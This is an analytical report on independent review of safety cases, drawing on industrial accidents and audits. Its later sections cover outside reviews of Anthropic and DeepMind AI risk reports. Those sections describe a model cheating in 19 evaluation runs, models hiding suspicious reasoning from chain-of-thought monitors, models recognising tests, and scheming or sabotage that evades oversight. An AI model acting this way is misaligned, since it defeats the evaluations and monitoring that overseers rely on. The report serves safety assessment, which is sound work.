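Without evidence of the team's ability, nobody knows which row applies, and builders will be tempted to assume the bottom one. A coordinator could plant flaws in the test equipment, such as a partly blocked vent or a broken level switch, and count how many the team finds. Five planted flaws would be too few, because a team that finds only 55 per cent of flaws would still find all five about one time in twenty.

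The planted flaws must also be as hard to find as the real ones. The AI investigator's detection rate would be 94 per cent for the animal-welfare behaviour and 27 per cent for the deference. A failed search would justify raising confidence from 70 per cent to 97 per cent at the higher rate, but only to 76 per cent at the lower one. Builders will probably plant kinds of flaws they already know about, such as a blocked pipe, so an outsider should choose at least some of the flaws, using accident reports from plants whose designers made different assumptions.

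## Independent review in hazardous industries

A red team can show that a system fails, but independent reviewers decide, or advise on, whether the whole safety case is good enough. A reviewer can be independent of the builders in one respect but not in another. For example, she may work for a different employer but share the builders' beliefs about a material such as resin.

### Degrees of independence

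IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires an assessment of whether each system is safe enough. The assessor must be more independent of the builders when the system's safety functions have to be more reliable. The standard grades these functions from level 1, where a function may fail almost one time in ten when needed, to level 4, where it may fail less than one time in 10,000.

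| Minimum assessor | When IEC 61508 accepts this | What the separation removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Level 1, and level 2 for familiar designs | Attachment to her own work | The same manager, deadline and assumptions |
| Another department | Level 2 for new or complex designs, level 3 for familiar ones | The project's manager and deadline | The company's interest in selling the system, and beliefs common in the company |
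| Another organisation | Level 3 for new or complex designs, level 4 | The company's control over her career | A fee from the builders, and beliefs common in the industry |

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, is less strict. For its second-highest grade of risk, the assessor must come from another team and report to a different manager. For the highest grade, the assessor must be independent, in management, resources and authority to release the product, from the department that did the work. One of the carmaker's own employees can meet this requirement. Even IEC 61508 lets a large company count one of its own divisions as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate enough.

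Separation within a company may still help. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one credit rating agency. The team that dealt with the business side was closer to the customers, and it judged complex bundles of debt less accurately than the team that monitored ratings. The gap between their judgements also predicted later downgrades.

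These degrees of independence mainly address the assessor's motives and incentives. They don't guarantee that the assessor knows anything the builders don't. An engineer from another company who learned vent design from the same textbook as the builders may also assume that only gas leaves the vessel, while a chemist at the builders' own company may have seen a similar mixture froth. The engineer would still count as more independent. The standards also require assessors to be competent, and the most obviously competent people often have the same training as the builders.

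### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

Suppose two reviewers each miss a serious flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. If their errors are correlated, the formula needs a second term, where p is each reviewer's chance of missing the flaw and r is the correlation:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the flaw 12 per cent of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12), three times as often as if their errors were independent. When the first reviewer misses the flaw, the second misses it 60 per cent of the time instead of 20.

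A less skilled reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the second reviewer misses 40 per cent of flaws, twice as many as the first, but her errors are independent of his. Together they miss 8 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the two more skilled reviewers whose errors are correlated.

Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem either. A correlation of 0.5 can arise when all the reviewers share a blind spot that hides one flaw in nine, and each separately misses a tenth of the other flaws. Each reviewer still misses 20 per cent overall, but adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would not uncover the flaws it hides.

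| Number of reviewers | Flaws all of them miss if errors are independent | Flaws all of them miss if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 2 | 4 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 3 | 0.8 per cent | 11.2 per cent |
| 4 | 0.16 per cent | 11.1 per cent |

In the right-hand column, the third and fourth reviewers add almost nothing. A company would do better to spend the money on one person who doesn't have the blind spot. But companies rarely know how correlated their reviewers' errors are. They could find out by planting flaws in a safety case and recording which ones each reviewer misses, as with red teams. Without such a test, three signatures on a safety case may not represent three separate judgements.

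### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. As a barrister, he had led the official inquiry and written its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

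BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's recent safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft completed it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

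The safety case was meant to find dangers such as the hot pipe, but many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. A fleet that loses one aircraft to this kind of fire every 50 years on average still has about a 55 per cent chance of going 30 years without a loss. In a 2013 speech to the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave said that people had not taken fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s as a warning and had come to treat them as normal. By the time of the safety case, the Nimrods were old, the air force was flying them heavily, and the ministry kept extending their service.

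According to the Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE planned its phases poorly and rushed the work. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which covered the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly and that they could sign it off.

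QinetiQ was a separate organisation, as IEC 61508 requires of assessors for the most critical systems. It hadn't designed the Nimrod and had no past decisions to defend. But the Review found that QinetiQ did not read BAE's reports or otherwise check the work before accepting the sign-off, and held it partly responsible. The ministry's own team had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser, so QinetiQ's role was never clear. A reviewer could have found the main problem without understanding aircraft fuel systems, by counting the hazards still marked "Open" and asking why.

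The ministry's team was also short of people and attention. UKMAMS OBA's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a copy of one of the Review's chapters, describes years of budget cuts, mergers and outsourcing of work that military personnel had done. A customer in that position needs an independent adviser more than usual but is less able to notice when the adviser is doing little.

The Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Haddon-Cave knew how the aircraft had caught fire when he wrote this, so hindsight may have made the danger look easier to spot than it was. BAE said the cause "will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But the safety case was unfinished, and this was clear without hindsight.

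*MASSC Issue 3*, the British Military Aviation Authority's manual on air safety cases, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its example. The lesson for the resin reactor is to give the independent reviewer a defined task that she can't complete by attending a meeting. She could be required to list every open hazard and defeater herself, from the records, and to state in writing which documents she read and which tests she asked someone to repeat.

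### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Many of the people who checked the design of the Boeing 737 MAX knew it well but worked for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long delegated part of its certification work to people in industry. For the MAX, Boeing selected and managed the employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

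A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and published its report in 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond much faster. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the regulator. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

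Before the crashes, some aviation engineers thought the system of delegation protected well against bias. In the 2014 mailing-list thread where Leveson debated safety cases, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, these representatives didn't suffer badly from it. Tom Ferrell, a consultant, replied that several of them and some government specialists usually looked at the same data, and that at least one was supposed to be free of the project's budget and schedule pressures. He added that the system broke down when those pressures intruded, or when reviewers checked the format of the data instead of its technical content, which he was seeing more and more.

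Ferrell's description fits the correlation arithmetic. Several representatives who check one another's work provide several judgements, but those judgements are correlated if the representatives all want to protect the same launch date.

Delegating certification work doesn't by itself make aircraft unsafe. In testimony on offshore drilling published by the MIT Energy Initiative, Leveson cited commercial aviation as an industry with an extremely low accident rate. The industry achieved that rate while delegating certification work. The manufacturer's employees may also find problems that an overstretched regulator would miss. The weakness is in how they handle a finding that could delay the aircraft. A law passed in 2020 keeps delegation but gives the FAA a say in which employees do the work and forbids the manufacturer to interfere with them. This changes the reporting line while still using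 the builders' knowledge.

In the two aircraft examples, QinetiQ worked outside the manufacturer but did not look closely, while Boeing's representatives saw the details but their careers depended on Boeing. The reactor's owner could avoid both problems by pairing an outside reviewer with a designer who must answer the reviewer's questions, and letting only the reviewer approve the safety case.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

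An outside reviewer with the time and skill to find a problem may still hesitate to report it if the builders hired her and can replace her. Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing this arrangement would make auditors more accurate. Their trial is the strongest available evidence on reviewers' incentives because they assigned the change at random and checked the auditors' reports against separate measurements.

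Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred factories from using the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and any firm caught filing false reports could lose its licence. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, and some auditors were evidently inventing their figures.

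The trial included all 473 factories that qualified for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund. At 45,000 rupees, it was enough to pay for real measurements.
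- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more. The best half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also had the engineers check readings at factories under the old system to measure how often auditors there had reported falsely. The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings just below the legal limit. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

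| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Reformed | 39 per cent | 14 per cent |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the particle limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

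Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported higher pollution at factories in the reformed group. The improvement therefore didn't come from recruiting more honest firms. Nor did it come just from making firms richer, because they would have had the extra money when they audited the other factories too.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than among factories under the old system. A few extremely dirty factories in the latter group account for part of this gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of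 the improvement came from the worst polluters, which also faced the greatest threat of punishment from the regulator.

The trial is one of the few studies of a debiasing procedure to measure its effect on real-world outcomes as well as on what reviewers report. But it tested the four parts as a package, so its results don't show which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, though the researchers had not randomised the timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen.

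The trial concerned pollution audits, which differ from safety cases in two ways. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading within days to see whether the auditor was right, but nobody can measure whether a relief system will hold in every credible runaway. The Gujarat auditors also often had reason to know that their figures were false. The trial therefore shows that better incentives can reduce dishonest reporting, but it provides much less evidence about reviewers who sincerely believe a bad safety case. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, the type of pay changed what agents told their clients but not their private estimates.

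Parts of the reform would still work for the reactor. The owner could pay into a fund, and the regulator could draw an assessor at random from a list of people who understand runaway reactions. A second laboratory could repeat one in five of the tests that the assessor had accepted, without telling her which. If she had wrongly accepted five tests, the laboratory would have a 67 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. The builders could no longer choose a lenient assessor, but they would still choose which tests to run. The laboratory should therefore also be free to run a test of its own, such as one with the vessel 85 per cent full.

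### Third-party audits of chemical plants

The United States has usually let chemical companies audit themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates plants that hold large amounts of toxic or flammable substances through its Risk Management Program, which requires regular checks that a plant is following the rules. The federal government has repeatedly changed its position on whether an outsider should do these checks.

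Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* traces the history of the requirement for third-party audits. The Obama administration published a rule in 2017 that required them in some circumstances, mainly after an accident. The first Trump administration withdrew much of the rule in 2019, before companies had to comply with the audit requirement. The Biden administration brought third-party audits back in 2024 and gave companies until 10 May 2027 to comply.

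On 24 February 2026, the EPA proposed another reversal in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) describes two options. The first would abolish the third-party audit requirement, although the EPA would still use these audits when settling enforcement cases. The second would require these audits only at plants with two reportable accidents in five years, and the requirement would expire after ten years. According to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the EPA had stopped taking public comments by August and expected to issue a final rule later in the year. Until then, the 2024 rule and its 2027 deadline remain in effect.

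Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* explains that the EPA argues the older rules worked well enough because reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. This 45 per cent drop happened without a general requirement for third-party audits. But the figures can't show whether the audits would have reduced accidents further, because no company had yet had to comply with the requirement. Changes in the number of plants, what they make and how reliably they report accidents could also explain part of the drop.

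The requirement might not produce clear evidence even if it survives. Suppose 80 plants a year have to hire outside auditors, and one in 20 would otherwise have another accident within a year, which makes four expected accidents. If the audits prevented half, the average would fall to two, but a count that averages four often drops to two by chance. The EPA would need many years of data, or a trial like the one in Gujarat that measured something more common than accidents, such as false entries in inspection records.

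The proposal leaves open how auditors should be independent. The second option would also change the rules on auditors' independence and on reporting to a company's board. Under either administration's version, the plant still hires the auditor, much as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. Engineers who inspect relief valves may be more honest than the Gujarat auditors were, and American plants face lawsuits after an accident, but no trial has tested whether these safeguards are enough.

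### Accident rates and safety-case regimes

Britain introduced offshore safety cases and independent verification along with many other changes after Piper Alpha, so their effect on accident rates is hard to isolate.

Comparisons between countries are suggestive. The US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. At the time, American rules mostly prescribed specific equipment and procedures, while British and Norwegian rules made companies show that they were controlling their own risks.

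However, most offshore workplace deaths come from falls, lifting accidents and similar events, while a safety case is mainly about explosions and fires. Leveson's testimony, on the MIT Energy Initiative's website, warns against confusing the two kinds of risk. Injuries to individual workers are easy to count, so managers may think that the plant is becoming safer when the risk of a major accident is growing. European regulators also differed from American ones in funding, expertise and the role they gave to workers, any of which could explain some of the gap.

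Leveson prefers the example of the US Navy, which lost a submarine every two to three years on average before 1963. After the *Thresher* sank that year, the navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which checks that each submarine's hull and other critical parts will keep water out and that the submarine can surface in an emergency. Technical specialists outside the project's management must approve the work, and separate staff audit it. In the next 48 years the navy lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been through full SUBSAFE certification. Leveson incorrectly told an audience in 2011 that it had lost none.

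At the earlier rate, the navy would have lost about 19 submarines in those 48 years, so chance can't explain the improvement. But the programme combined independent approval with better materials, stricter records and design changes. SUBSAFE also covers a narrow set of dangers that the navy understands well. Its success is good evidence that a demanding programme with independent checks can work, but it doesn't show how much those checks would achieve on their own, or for a new kind of resin.

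After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced people from other plants to review each plant's safety. The results can affect the plant's insurance, which gives managers a financial reason to fix problems. The reviewers know the technology almost as well as the plant's builders and operators do, but they have a different employer. They also have a stake in the result, because an accident at one nuclear plant damages the whole industry. However, they are likely to share the industry's assumptions because they have spent their careers in it.

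Habli and colleagues regard reports of successful projects that used safety cases as little more than detailed anecdotes. They think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than other uses of the same money, such as following detailed rules for each industry, instead of asking whether safety cases work at all. Safety cases almost certainly have some effect, if only because they cost money that companies could have spent on other safety work. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to set out rival explanations of how safety cases might help or do harm, watch engineers at work, and then design studies to test which explanations are right.

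Independent review could improve safety in at least two ways. Reviewers might find flaws that the builders missed, or the builders might take more care because they expect a review. Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution after their audits became more accurate, which fits the second explanation. Researchers could tell half of a group of design teams at the start that outsiders will review their work, and tell the other half only when they have finished. If the forewarned teams submit designs with fewer flaws, that would suggest that the prospect of review improves their work. The flaws that reviewers then find in both groups would show how much the review itself adds.

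Hawkins recommends independent reviews at several points while a team develops its safety case. Early reviews could help because a reviewer who questions a reactor's vent at the drawing stage can ask for a wider pipe without delaying the plant by months.

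## Outside reviews of AI developers' own safety cases

Some AI developers now publish arguments by their own staff that their models are safe enough to use. Outsiders have started to review these arguments, and the published reviews show in detail what builders miss. The reviewers list their objections, often rate how serious each one is, and sometimes record what the developer changed in response.

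Most of the reviews come from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. It has examined several reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic calls them risk reports because it does not claim to have reached a level of risk set in advance, but they otherwise work much like safety cases.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development as very low. A model that could do most of researchers' work might speed up progress in weapons or AI, which could upset the balance of power between countries or cause people to lose control of the technology. Anthropic argued that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to automating all of this work. The company focused on AI research, the field it knows best, and asked whether the model could match an entry-level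 researcher.

Anthropic's tests for whether a model matched an entry-level researcher were becoming too easy for Opus 4.6. It reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set. For another set, the designer had chosen 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could rule out a match, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test could therefore no longer show that the model couldn't do the job, though the score doesn't prove that it could. Anthropic kept its conclusion and based it mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

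The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could. Staff said the model could not manage week-long, loosely defined tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

Their first answers were less reassuring. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) points out that three people had said a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. When Anthropic contacted those five, four put the chance below 50 per cent. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

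Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That is plausible, because the question contains several conditions and is easy to misread. But the eleven who gave the reassuring answer could have misread it too, and Anthropic did not report following up with them.

### A remedy for each flaw

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR published its findings in May in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The table pairs the survey's flaws with remedies.

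| Flaw | How it could hide a risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Someone who thinks 40 per cent and someone who thinks 0.1 per cent give the same answer | Add an answer such as "below 1 per cent", or let people write any percentage |
| The question stood under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see" | Staff learn which answer the company expects | Use neutral wording |
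| Anthropic followed up only with the five whose answers suggested a higher risk | It corrects mistakes in one direction only | Follow up with everyone, and publish the first answers |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | A possible yes disappears | Report the answer as missing |
| Only 16 people answered, and some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model | The sample may leave out people who have seen the model do more | Ask more people, and report how long each one used which version |
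| People judge AI's effect on their own work poorly | Everyone may be wrong in the same direction | Also track measures such as spending on AI research and the efficiency of algorithms |

METR recommended most of these remedies, but not following up with everyone. It rated the first and last flaws as significant, meaning they created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion. In the first version of its review, it also rated the miscounted answer as significant.

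The first flaw alone means that the survey doesn't support the conclusion that the chance of crossing the threshold is very low. Even if all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic would have received the same final answers that it reported.

METR treated the one-sided follow-up as minor. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries. But this kind of follow-up can distort a survey even without pressure. Suppose eight of 16 people think that a model could do the job and eight think it couldn't, but two people in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. The mistakes cancel, so the count is still eight to eight. If the company then checks only the eight who said yes, it finds the two who misread the question and lowers the count to six. Both corrections are honest, but the survey now undercounts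 the people who think the model could do the job. The resin reactor's designers did the same when they checked the pressure sensor only after a bad result.

The small sample matters less, but it still weakens the result. Even if all 16 had immediately said no, 17 per cent of the company's technical staff could have disagreed, because a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. A larger sample would fix this problem but would not correct a shared blind spot.

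METR also rated two other gaps as significant, and no survey could have fixed them. First, Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research. Progress might still speed up enough to be dangerous if a model ran all the experiments while people chose the questions. Second, Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument with evidence. A reader without inside knowledge could find both gaps by asking what else must be true for the conclusion to follow.

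### Agreeing with a conclusion for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the months of public use since the release, during which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

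Months of public use are fairly good evidence about what a model can do. Many users would have liked to automate their research, and a success would have been hard to keep quiet. However, this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A safety case has to support a decision before anyone knows how it will turn out, so a good outcome doesn't fix a weak argument. If builders hear only that an outside reviewer agreed with them, they could easily treat the weak survey as a success, much as people treat a near miss as one.

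Anthropic planned two corrections in response to METR's comments. It would say that one person had never directly answered the main question, and it would describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", the word used in the survey. METR therefore wrote a second version of its review, which removed one significant issue and one minor issue and left four significant and three minor ones. The corrections made Anthropic's description of the survey more accurate but added no new evidence about the model.

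### Reviews of the sabotage reports

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might tamper with safety research or hide a weakness in important code. In the first report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

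METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

The drop shows that Anthropic responded to criticism, but it doesn't show that the models became safer. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the edits it made after the reviews focused on describing the existing situation more clearly and did not add new safeguards. At the reactor, the equivalent would be explaining the vent calculation more clearly without widening the vent. A clearer explanation is still useful because it makes the mistake easier for a reader to find.

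One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find that it had been wrong about its own model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out while behaving no better. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including one about this kind of training. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the models' written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

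This is better evidence for outside review than any count of issues. Anthropic had the relevant facts, and METR could not have found them without its help, but nobody at Anthropic corrected the answer until an outsider asked for details. A more specific question had the same effect at BlackBerry QNX.

METR also tried to check the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One person can't confirm much about a large company, so the review still depended heavily on Anthropic answering in good faith.

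The second sabotage report covered Opus 4.6. In its March 2026 review, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic's tests of the model's goals might be unreliable if the model could recognise that it was being tested. The second was that Anthropic had shown very little about the upper limit of the model's abilities, for which its main evidence was the same survey of 16 staff.

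While measuring how long a task the models could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR did not use identical equipment or checks for the two models. These and other lapses made METR suspect that Anthropic's assessment had missed similar behaviour.

METR's agreement again depended partly on events after the release. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. Such a record is much weaker evidence about hidden intentions than about abilities. Suppose a harmless model would get through its first weeks without a known incident 99 times in 100, and a model that was waiting for a better opportunity would do so 95 times in 100. That record would then multiply the odds that the model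 is harmless by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

METR's response to a faulty Anthropic experiment is a good example of how to weigh awkward evidence. In the experiment, Opus 4.6 had seemed better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated this skill. METR became slightly less worried about the skill, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A builder hoping for a good result might have drawn only the first conclusion.

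Some of METR's recommendations deal with errors that a builder's own tools may share. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade some of the tests of Opus 4.6, and METR suggested using several different models for important reviews, with people checking their judgements. It also recommended keeping some tests out of development, so that Anthropic could not tune a model to pass them, and attacking the systems that monitor the models. Later that month, METR published a red-team exercise against Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to its *Featured Research*.

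### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic also had its own Alignment Stress-Testing team review the sabotage reports. In 2025, Anthropic let both this team and METR read the passages it removed from the public version and asked them whether removing those passages was justified. It then edited the report in response to both reviews.

The two groups therefore saw much the same text, but they differed in their independence and their access to other information. The stress-testing team shares an employer with the authors, which under IEC 61508 would count as separation by department at best. It can also talk to colleagues every day and learn things that nobody thought to write down. METR had to request such information item by item. It asked for further details in five areas when reviewing the first sabotage report and raised more than two dozen points when reviewing the second.

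It is hard to say how much METR added to the internal review. Anthropic revised the 2025 report in coordination with both groups, so readers can't trace each improvement to one of them. METR also received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. That probably saved time, but if the groups had worked separately, readers could have used the overlap between their objections to estimate how many problems both missed. METR could have listed its own objections before reading the internal review.

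The staff survey shows that an internal review does not catch everything. METR mentions that Anthropic also reviewed the February report internally, and the miscounted answer was still in it in late April. The internal reviewers may not have seen the individual answers, or they may have raised the problem without getting it fixed. Either way, the mistake was easy to correct once somebody compared the summary with the 16 replies.

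### A review of Google DeepMind's case with little contact

Outsiders can also review a safety case without the developer's close involvement. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that the model's developers did not intend.

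DeepMind first claims that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities. If the first claim is right, lacking either one would be enough to keep the model from causing severe harm through scheming.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case and noted their concerns separately, so that they would not influence one another. They then worked through it with Assurance 2.0, the framework that asks reviewers to look for defeaters and write counter-cases.

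The curse of knowledge may explain several of their findings, which concern details that may have seemed obvious inside the company. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the case covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might connect to it.

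The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers responded with two accidents that did severe harm without any stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

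The CrowdStrike failure is a serious problem for DeepMind's claim. The Knight Capital loss is a weaker example because it was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both failures were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to make a deliberate fault look accidental. That might take some skill at deception, but the two cases suggest it could take less than DeepMind assumed.

The reviewers then developed three counter-cases:

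- The tests cannot support the conclusion. They cover a narrow range of tasks, some overlap, and DeepMind did not prove that the model was trying its best.
- People may not be able to oversee the model. It can work faster than they can check, and reviewers get tired or trust its output too readily.
- Testing the product is not enough. Aviation and nuclear companies also have to show that their working methods and organisation are sound, and DeepMind's case did not do this.

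Barrett and colleagues also used the reasoning behind likelihood ratios to weigh DeepMind's test results. They judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks DeepMind had tested, but only weakly supported claims about how the model would behave in real use. The two people who did this work found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but said the outputs were not directly useful. They recommend the exercise if there is time. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's expectation that the thinking would matter more than the figures.

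The review does not show how well the method works. Nobody knows whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm through scheming, so there is no correct answer to check the reviewers' findings against and no way to count false alarms. Robin Bloomfield helped to devise Assurance 2.0 and co-wrote the review, so the verdict that the method succeeded comes partly from one of its builders. A controlled test with planted flaws would provide better evidence.

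The reviewers also tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, as Leveson recommends, and judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had published it as research. If it was research, some of the missing documents are less surprising. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

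The reviewers of DeepMind's case had little contact with the company, which probably made some of their objections harder to settle. METR dropped at least three minor objections to the second sabotage report after Anthropic privately supplied more information, and DeepMind might have answered some of the questions about its case in the same way. But a reviewer who talks to the builders for weeks may come to see the system as they do. Having little contact reduced that risk for the DeepMind reviewers, though it also meant they spent much of their time working out things the company could have told them.

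### Access, choice of reviewer and the right to publish

The terms of these reviews varied considerably, even among those METR carried out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rather than evaluating a developer's argument.

| Terms | METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR's assessment of four companies | The review of DeepMind's case |
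|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | Non-public documents and answers to questions | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | The published case and one clarification |
| What they judged | Anthropic's argument | Risks that METR chose to examine | DeepMind's argument |
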